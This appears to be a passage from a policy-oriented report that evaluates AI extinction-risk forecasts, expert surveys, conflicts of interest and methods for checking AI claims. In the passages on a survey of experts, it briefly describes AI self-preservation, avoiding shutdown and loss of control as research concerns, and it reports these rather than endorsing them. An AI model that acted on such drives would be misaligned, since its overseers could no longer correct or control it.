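Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, and they were not a random sample of their field. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) pointed out that 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The 3% figure therefore comes from a small group of volunteers, many of them with ties to effective altruism, one of the communities Marshall distrusts.

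The decimal places in these forecasts are not reliable either. When the institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds ("1 in 1,000") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's staff thought the answer format probably affected experienced forecasters less, but had not tested this.

Four months of debate changed few minds, but both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent existential risks. An official deciding only where to assign the next researcher may not need to choose between the two estimates.

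### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute scored the forecasts on these questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the 38 questions were about AI's performance on tests of ability. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

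| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups thought all four results unlikely, but the experts were less wrong each time, giving probabilities 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters'. The results share a cause, because language models improved faster than expected at nearly everything. It is therefore safer to treat them as not much more than one surprise, with a ratio of around 3. If they were independent, we could multiply the four ratios and get about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better.

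On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were further off. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster technical change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

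Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile. But the typical participant didn't beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

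### Were the accurate forecasters less worried?

The institute also checked whether participants who did well on the 38 questions held different views about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The more accurate participants were neither more nor less worried than the others. This weakens the argument that officials should prefer the superforecasters' low estimate of 0.38% because superforecasters have proven skill. People with high reciprocal scores also gave lower estimates of extinction risk, which seemed to support the same conclusion. But if forecasting skill led people to discount the danger, we would expect the more accurate participants to be less worried. The result doesn't support the alarmed position either.

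It would be a mistake to conclude that skill and beliefs about extinction are unrelated. With 169 people, a correlation has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way, and dropouts make it wider. Scores on 38 questions are also a noisy measure of skill, and noise shrinks a correlation:

measured correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability here is the correlation between people's scores on one set of questions and their scores on another set of the same size and kind. If reliability were 0.25, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which a study of this size could easily miss.

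A larger set of similar questions would reduce the noise, but it might still test the wrong skill. Ordinary scoring gives nearly the same scores to forecasters who differ only about very rare events, as Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate with two imaginary forecasters.

The participants most and least concerned about AI also largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing correction. That may be true, but the same pattern would appear if the two sides disagreed mainly about systems far more capable than those of 2024. Either way, a question that both sides answer alike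 can't show which side is right, so the institute has since had concerned and skeptical forecasters look for questions that would divide them.

The next set of forecasts can be checked in 2030. One concerns whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI is roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom will have said this, and experts gave 9%.

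### Forecasts since the tournament

Superforecasters had underestimated AI before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Steinhardt's own predictions and the pooled forecast of the website Metaculus were the best calibrated. Machine-learning researchers had corrected some of their error by the second year, but the superforecasters hadn't.

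The pattern continued into 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September.

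The largest error concerned original mathematics. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts expected faster progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may take several years to validate the result formally.

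Todd judges that leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. A listener who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well. This verdict is less firm than the others, because executives make many public statements and the result depends on which ones a reviewer counts. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, also predicted slightly faster progress overall than occurred, with events moving at 70% to 90% of its pace. But it underestimated earnings, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

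Superforecasters do not always expect slower AI progress than experts do. The institute surveyed its panel again in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters had raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts had. They also expected that by 2028 AI would handle, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while experts expected this by 2030. An official who trusted experts over superforecasters on the speed of AI because of the 2025 scoring would have picked the group that expected slower progress on these tasks.

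### What worried forecasters got right

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 survey respondents, most of them early in AI careers. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction, so the results show how well a group mostly worried about AI risk predicted one year of progress.

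| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Score on Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

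The forecasters predicted AI test scores well and did not overestimate them overall. They were much worse at predicting how the world would respond, underestimating revenue by almost half and overestimating public concern by a factor of three. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the test scores no more accurately than those who expected it later.

The survey also included questions about risk. OpenAI rates its models on how dangerous their abilities are, and the forecasters gave a 30% chance that its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, which it did. They had thought it unlikely that a model could give much help to someone with only basic training. They gave better than even odds that the ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting on their own would rise, and both did. These were the closest that anyone in the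 survey came to forecasting harm, but the ratings describe what a person could do with a model, or what the model could do by itself, rather than actual injuries or deaths.

### Why speed is only part of the danger

Being right about the speed of AI progress supports one step in the argument for catastrophe. In simplified form:

chance of catastrophe = chance that very powerful AI arrives × chance of catastrophe if it does

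Test scores are evidence about the first factor. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because fewer people answered.) So a typical superforecaster who became certain AGI was coming by 2070 would raise their extinction estimate about fourfold, but it would still be below the 2% threshold in the earlier example of a cheap precaution. Most of the gap between the two groups would remain because it comes from the second factor.

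The 0.38% figure from 2022 is probably out of date. In the 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100, most likely by about 2047 if it came at all. The members and the definition differed between the two surveys, so the figures can't simply be combined. But an official who hears 0.38% quoted today should ask whether the forecasters who gave it still believe it.

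Hadshar lists what the tournament's teams argued about besides timing. Skeptics said that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, that millions of people live in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves, perhaps with AI's help. Worried participants replied that an AI system could use biological weapons or attack supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. The two sides also disagreed about whether people would hand AI control of critical systems. A high score on FrontierMath provides little evidence on any of these questions.

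AI can progress quickly without quickly changing the economy. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that GDP and employment would not have changed much by now, even though AI progressed much faster than they expected. Someone who had predicted the test scores perfectly but assumed the economy would change just as quickly would have been badly wrong about jobs.

Forecasting skill may also weaken as questions become more unusual. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this carries over to conditional questions, which include warnings about superintelligence. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that across about a million questions, forecasts pooled from large groups of people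 generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some of the areas where mistakes matter most.

### One failure on each side

In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website by AI Forecast Ledger, marks the forecast that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 as a miss. Because the forecast was about harm to a profession, the miss is weak evidence about extinction, but it counts a little against Hinton's judgement of how quickly a technical advance changes the world.

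In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's breakthroughs in mathematics. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. This is evidence against Marcus's judgment of what AI will soon be able to do. It therefore weakens his assurance that machines won't try to take over "anytime soon", to the extent that he bases it on their limited abilities. It doesn't affect his criticism of how AI companies behave.

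### What makes a track record usable

To judge a forecaster's track record, a policymaker needs more than one embarrassing quotation from each man and needs to know that the questions were fixed before the answers were known. *Hurtling through 2026* lists two tasks in each of five areas for AI to manage by the end of the year, an easier one with an estimated 80% chance of success and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If the forecasts are well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. One result was ambiguous, so it also helps to name a judge in advance. Five tasks at each level are too few to prove much, since even if each easier task had exactly an 80% chance, all five would succeed about a third of the time.

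The record also has to include every prediction. AI Forecast Ledger had graded five forecasts by September 2026, and only one had come true. But the site picks "the loudest public predictions about AI", which may well be less accurate than average. It also marks a forecast wrong if the predicted event doesn't happen by the deadline, which is partly why its assessment of company leaders is so much harsher than Todd's. Todd reports the results of five of his own formal forecasts, including two that were much too low. A reader can learn more from that list than from a selection of hits or misses, because the misses on it show the direction of his errors.

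Finally, judging a forecaster's record requires comparing it with a simple rule, because someone who always predicts no disaster this year will nearly always be right. For AI progress, the natural rule is that the current trend will continue, and it is surprisingly hard to beat. Todd's early forecasts were too low largely because he thought the faster growth that began in 2024 might not last, and Epoch AI found that some people underestimated the Cybench score because they hadn't extended the existing trend. A forecaster who correctly predicted rapid progress deserves credit for skill only if extending the trend would have given a worse answer.

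## What do agreement and interests show in the AI risk dispute?

People on both sides of the AI risk dispute say that most experts agree with them and that their opponents stand to gain from their claims. A policymaker can check the claim about agreement against several surveys, though their respondents and questions differed. Interests are harder to assess because a speaker can profit from a true claim.

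### How worried AI researchers are

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It ran the latest in 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports that over half of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently and severely disempower it.

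Earlier medians were mostly lower. In the 2016 survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, each respondent in 2023 answered two questions about such outcomes, and the project used four wordings in all. One wording had a median of 10% and the others 5%. The 2024 result is therefore higher than the 5% medians but not the 10% one.

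About 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey took part. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. If half of respondents give extinction at least a 10% chance, and researchers with that view are twice as likely to reply as their colleagues, the true share is a third. For the true share to be 5%, they would have to be 19 times as likely to reply. So the survey is good evidence that serious worry is common among AI researchers, though not that it is the majority view. It is poor evidence that the chance of extinction really is 10%, because AI researchers have misjudged even the speed of progress in their own field.

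A larger survey seems to point the other way. In the summer of 2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) analyses 4,260 replies. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. More people named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) or misinformation (8.8%). Another 4% named alignment and control (keeping AI systems in line with human wishes), which overlaps with existential risk. The 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the survey, and 5.3% finished it.

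These results are compatible, because a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues infer that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence, but a person's biggest worry is weak evidence of how likely they think other risks are.

They also criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters and for focusing on existential risk. The suspicion about sponsors applies to them too, since they work on responsible innovation and conclude that researchers and the public should talk more about present harms. An official will learn more from reading each survey question than from guessing which answer its sponsor wanted.

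Researchers agree more about prioritizing safety than about how likely the risks are. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted the field to give safety a higher priority, up from 47% in 2016, and Alexander gives a similar figure of 72% for 2024. The 2021 paper's definition of safety included making systems more robust and trustworthy, so a researcher who finds talk of extinction absurd could easily support giving safety a higher priority.

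*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. That doesn't show they expect a catastrophe. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and one truck driver's main concern was losing his job.

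### What the risk specialists said

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries who work on AI's dangers. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three rounds. For each of 18 of the 24 risks, the experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons.

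"Catastrophic" had a much weaker meaning here than in the AI Impacts surveys. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would a financial loss of more than $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues first set the loss threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some AI risks already cost more than that each year. An official who hears that experts see a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 could easily think they mean extinction.

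The percentages are also means, which a few very high estimates can pull up. For one of the 2023 AI Impacts questions, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

Members of the Delphi panel needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 to 163. Of the 826 people invited through trackable channels, 163 (20%) took part. The other 109 participants came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts. The panel members also saw each other's answers, which makes their agreement less independent.

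The panel is more useful for comparing risks than for estimating the chance of any one of them. If the volunteers were more worried than other experts about everything, all 24 figures would be too high, but their order could still be right. The order also depends on how the risks are ranked, though. Overreliance on AI came 20th by severity, but eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most.

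### Whether skeptical experts know the arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether AI experts know the basic ideas of safety research. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Among respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which exaggerates the gap. A third of respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it.

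People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. But worried people have more reason to read about safety, and the sample included safety researchers, who are both worried and familiar with the research.

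An experiment in the same survey gives some reason to doubt his explanation. Each participant read one of four short passages. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. If ignorance of the arguments were the main obstacle, the warnings should have changed some minds, but opinions moved only slightly whichever passage people read. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, so the experiment doesn't rule out his explanation.

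A person can also accept an idea without knowing its name. Just over half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. An official shouldn't dismiss a skeptical engineer for not knowing the term, but could describe the idea and ask what the engineer thinks is wrong with it.

Advocates on either side could quote this survey, in which 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. They may think the danger deserves research but gets too much publicity.

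### Who counts as an expert

Each survey's result depends partly on who its organisers counted as experts. AI Impacts asked people who publish AI research, and Saeri and colleagues asked people who study AI's harms. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's observation that a software developer isn't necessarily an expert in cybersecurity. Conversely, the safety researchers in Field's sample knew slightly less than the others about standard machine learning.

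These groups also reason differently. Field cites a distinction between two approaches drawn by the machine-learning researcher Steinhardt. Engineers start from present systems and look for problems likely to get worse. People with a more philosophical approach ask what very advanced systems would be like, and consider thought experiments that seem implausible for today's technology. An engineer may therefore be right that a present model has no drive to protect itself, and a safety researcher may also be right to worry that a later one could.

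An official can divide the question of extinction risk among different kinds of experts. People who build AI systems are best placed to predict what the next generation will be able to do, and safety researchers know most about whether current methods would keep it under control. Social scientists have studied how companies cut corners under competition and how regulators respond to accidents. Forecasters have practice in turning such judgements into probabilities. If a survey about extinction polls only one of these groups, its respondents will be experts on only part of the question.

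### How people come to be experts

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 young researchers already believe AI is very dangerous, and that one in five of them goes into safety research, compared with one in 100 of the others. The field then has 29 members, 20 of whom (69%) believed in the danger before they began. A poll of the field would find most members alarmed even if nobody had learned anything from the work.

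Self-selection can greatly change survey results. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked the audience a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median of 5%. The different wording and the gap of more than two years between the surveys may explain some of this, but people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are clearly not typical.

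People who build a technology are also a selected group, because those who expect little good from it tend to choose other work. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of AI researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier survey. The researchers might be more hopeful because they know more, but selection alone would produce a gap of this kind. When a worried employee quits in protest, the average level of worry among those who stay also falls, even though the technology hasn't changed.

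Selection can't explain the views of people who changed their minds after they joined a field. Hinton and Bengio spent decades building the technology, and both began warning about it in 2023. Their change of mind is better evidence than the opinion of someone who entered the field already alarmed. A safety researcher who became less worried after years of work would be equally informative. An official would need to know how many people changed their minds in each direction, because famous converts get far more attention than obscure ones.

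### The charge that warnings serve the companies

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies talk about future catastrophe to draw attention away from the harm they already cause. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making. In his account, politicians in early 2023 were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and the European Union's AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. Executives then began warning that AI could end civilisation, which made present harms look small and suggested that only the companies could control what they had made. By September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the warning and praising the companies' voluntary rules.

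He points out that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 observed one. He also notes that a 2016 US government document and a 2021 European Commission document left societal collapse out of their lists of AI risks.

This evidence fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but it also fits others. ChatGPT appeared between the 2021 document and von der Leyen's speech, and could have changed officials' minds without any strategy. Researchers also took the danger seriously long before 2023, as the 5% median from 2016 shows. Kayser-Bril thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story worked than agreed on it in secret. The Zurich experiment found no sign of distraction, although it tested members of the public, not the politicians he has in mind.

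Alexander describes two more versions of the charge. One is that the warnings are advertising, because they suggest that a product capable of killing everyone must also be capable of running an office. The other, which he calls the most popular, is that companies want rules so strict that only a few large firms could meet them.

Marshall's complaint in Talking Points Memo concerns ideology more than profit. Proof that an AI executive sincerely believes the warnings would rebut the charge that they are commercially motivated, but not Marshall's complaint.

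Even if a company's warning were purely commercially motivated, it would not be evidence that AI is safe. If the company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, an official should ignore it. The warning would be evidence of safety only if companies warned more often when the danger was not real, and none of the three versions implies that.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander calls all three stories "clearly false", partly because, he says, experts without company ties are just as concerned as those with them. He cites the AI Impacts survey, whose respondents were mostly academics. The survey shows that concern extends well beyond the companies, but comparing the two groups requires separate figures for company staff. Field's survey reports some as average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

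| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The academics were slightly more worried than the people in industry on two of the three statements. The sample included at most 18 people from industry, so chance could easily produce gaps this small. The figures are consistent with Alexander's claim, but they cover ordinary engineers and researchers, while the charge is mainly about executives. The safety researchers differ far more from both groups than those groups differ from each other.

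His examples of independent experts are uneven. He says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but also that Hinton worked at Google until 2023. A better example is Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano has no product to advertise, though a safety nonprofit depends on people believing in the danger.

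Alexander also argues that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. His best evidence is a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Amodei, Yudkowsky and others debated how to deal with the risk from superintelligence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei didn't work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said he feared that companies would neglect safety in an arms race.

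The 2013 record is strong evidence that Amodei didn't invent the danger to sell Anthropic's products, but weaker evidence about how his company uses the danger now. A locksmith who has long feared burglars may still exaggerate the risk to a customer. The record also shows Amodei talking with Yudkowsky, one of the writers Marshall distrusts, so an official can't treat the two men's warnings as fully independent.

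The same may not be true of Amodei's colleagues. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* account of a meeting at OpenAI where an adviser proposed that AI companies form a coalition to avoid an arms race. The adviser recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money?"

Finally, Alexander argues that such plots would be stupid. The politics of 2026 give this some support. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump had already resisted slowing AI down for fear of losing ground to China, so a company that wanted lighter rules had little reason to call for a slowdown. But the argument works less well against the charge that companies want strict rules to keep out competitors, because a slowdown that applied to everyone could protect whoever was ahead. China has dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants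 calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

### Those who profit from reassurance

Companies usually offer reassurance when someone calls their products dangerous. Kayser-Bril begins with a December 1953 meeting where American cigarette executives decided to answer the evidence on smoking by asking for more research. He adds that the nuclear industry has always played down the danger of its reactors, and that experts for Meta and YouTube recently told a court that the evidence of addictive design was too weak. His point is that this history makes the AI companies' warnings look strange. The history is also a reason to be wary when someone who sells AI says there is nothing to fear.

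Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the clearest example of someone with a financial interest in the dispute. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales. If he would call the warnings nonsense whether or not they were true, an official can learn very little from his opinion.

According to Alexander, LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Alexander's own tests count in LeCun's favour, because LeCun was dismissing fears of extinction from AI long before he founded the company. But he was working for Meta at the time, so he already had a commercial interest in AI. Others who reject those fears, such as Bender, have no AI company. An official who accepts Amodei's early warnings as a sign of sincerity should give LeCun's early dismissals similar credit.

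The companies that warn about future systems also reassure people about the ones they sell today. Common Dreams quotes Hubinger of Anthropic as saying that "the risk from present models is low", while warning that later ones could kill everyone. Both statements may be right. But the reassurance protects current sales, so an official should check it at least as carefully as the warning.

### Statements against the speaker's interest

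A statement is more likely to be sincere if the speaker loses something by making it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. His resignation made it easier to believe him when he wrote, in a post that Zeteo reproduces, that the insiders' fear is "not a marketing stunt".

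However, sincerity is only limited evidence that the danger is real. Suppose that 60% of insiders would believe in the danger if it were real, and 40% would believe in it if it weren't. Believers give warnings against their own interests 10% of the time, and non-believers only 1% of the time. Such a warning is then strong evidence that the insider believes in the danger, but it is only about 1.4 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't (6.4% against 4.6%). Even if non-believers never gave such warnings, the ratio would be only 1.5, because insiders are only 1.5 times as likely to believe in the danger if it is real.

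It is often hard to calculate how much someone loses overall by acting against their interests. A person who resigns loses shares but may gain an audience and a new career. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The employees would lose money if a slowdown reduced the value of their shares. But they asked only for the means to slow down, and any limits would also bind their companies' competitors. They therefore gave up much less by signing than Coxon did by resigning.

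Marshall writes in Talking Points Memo that many senior people in the AI industry have told him they are making decisions the public should make. People rarely argue for giving up their own power, so they may well be sincere. But they said this in private, so it didn't commit them to anything.

People who play down the danger can also speak against their own interest. A safety researcher who reports that a feared problem was easy to fix may put future grants at risk, and an investor in AI who says the technology is less capable than advertised may lose money. Someone who looks for such statements only among people alarmed about AI will find Coxon and Kokotajlo but miss these cases, which are less likely to make the news.

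## How can a policymaker's office check a claim?

Legislators may have to vote within days of hearing a warning about AI, so their staff need checks that take hours and require no training in machine learning. Staff can often find out who is behind a claim and whether the evidence is broad enough to support it. These checks won't settle whether Hinton or LeCun is right about superintelligence.

### Leaving the page

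The best evidence that the method of checking matters comes from a study of how people judge websites. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates think aloud as they evaluated live sites. Participants could leave a site at any time and search the web.

In one task, participants compared articles on bullying from two medical organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members, while the American College of Pediatricians is a splinter group of perhaps 200 to 500 that broke away over adoption by same-sex couples. In another task, they judged an article on minimumwage.com that said higher wages would do harm. The site belongs to the Employment Policies Institute, which was created by a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels.

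| Result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score for judging the College (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Mean score for judging the Academy (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Mean score for judging minimumwage.com (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Traced minimumwage.com to the public relations firm | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |

On minimumwage.com, the fact-checkers beat the historians by about 1.7 standard deviations. That is a very large gap, but its true size is uncertain because each group had only ten people.

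The fact-checkers succeeded by reading laterally, which means leaving a page to see what others say about its source. One spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for the organisation's name, and understood its politics in under two minutes. Most of the historians never investigated the organisation, and they often judged the site by features its owner controlled, such as the logo and the scientific layout. Seven of the ten historians commented on the article's references and were reassured by them, although four of the ten references led to an online dictionary, two news blogs and an advocacy group. Marshall came closer to the fact-checkers' method when he looked at who had written the works in the RAND report's footnotes.

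People can learn to do this. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues tested six 50-minute lessons in high-school government classes, with 499 students across the taught and comparison groups. Students who took the lessons improved more at judging websites than the comparison group did. The researchers didn't assign students at random, and results from teenagers judging websites may not carry over to legislative staff judging expert testimony.

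Lateral reading should work best on AI claims from obscure sources. An aide who has never heard of a new "institute for responsible innovation" can probably find out in a few minutes who funds it. The method helps much less with famous experts like Hinton and LeCun, because they aren't hiding who they are and a search will turn up admirers and critics of both. The fact-checkers also relied on Wikipedia and major newspapers, so Levy could object that the method works only for people who already trust suitable sources. A hidden sponsor also doesn't make a claim false, and the article on minimumwage.com could still have been right about food prices in Denmark.

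Staff can also leave the page to find the original version of a claim. An aide who hears that most AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of disaster can trace this to the AI Impacts survey, and then find the objection that worried researchers may have been more likely to reply.

### Comparing the claim with the test

Once an aide has the original source, she can compare its findings with the speaker's account of them. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) wrote *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford guide for policymakers, because companies often test an AI system on a narrow task and then announce a broad ability such as "reasoning". The guide recommends asking what exactly the claim is, what was tested, and whether the two match.

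Their main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which experts with PhDs score only 65%. They consider three claims that someone might base on a high score:

- The claim that the system can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences is mostly justified.
- The claim that it can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences needs more evidence, because GPQA leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions.
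- The claim that it can reason at graduate level in general is largely unsupported. It would need evidence from other kinds of reasoning, such as logic puzzles and philosophy.

Salaudeen and colleagues reach these verdicts by considering five kinds of validity. A test should cover all the relevant cases (content validity), agree with an established measure (criterion validity) and measure the quality it is meant to measure (construct validity). The result should also hold in other settings (external validity), and the test's designers should consider what will happen when others act on it (consequential validity). Salaudeen and colleagues call their scoring subjective, so two careful aides could disagree about a borderline case.

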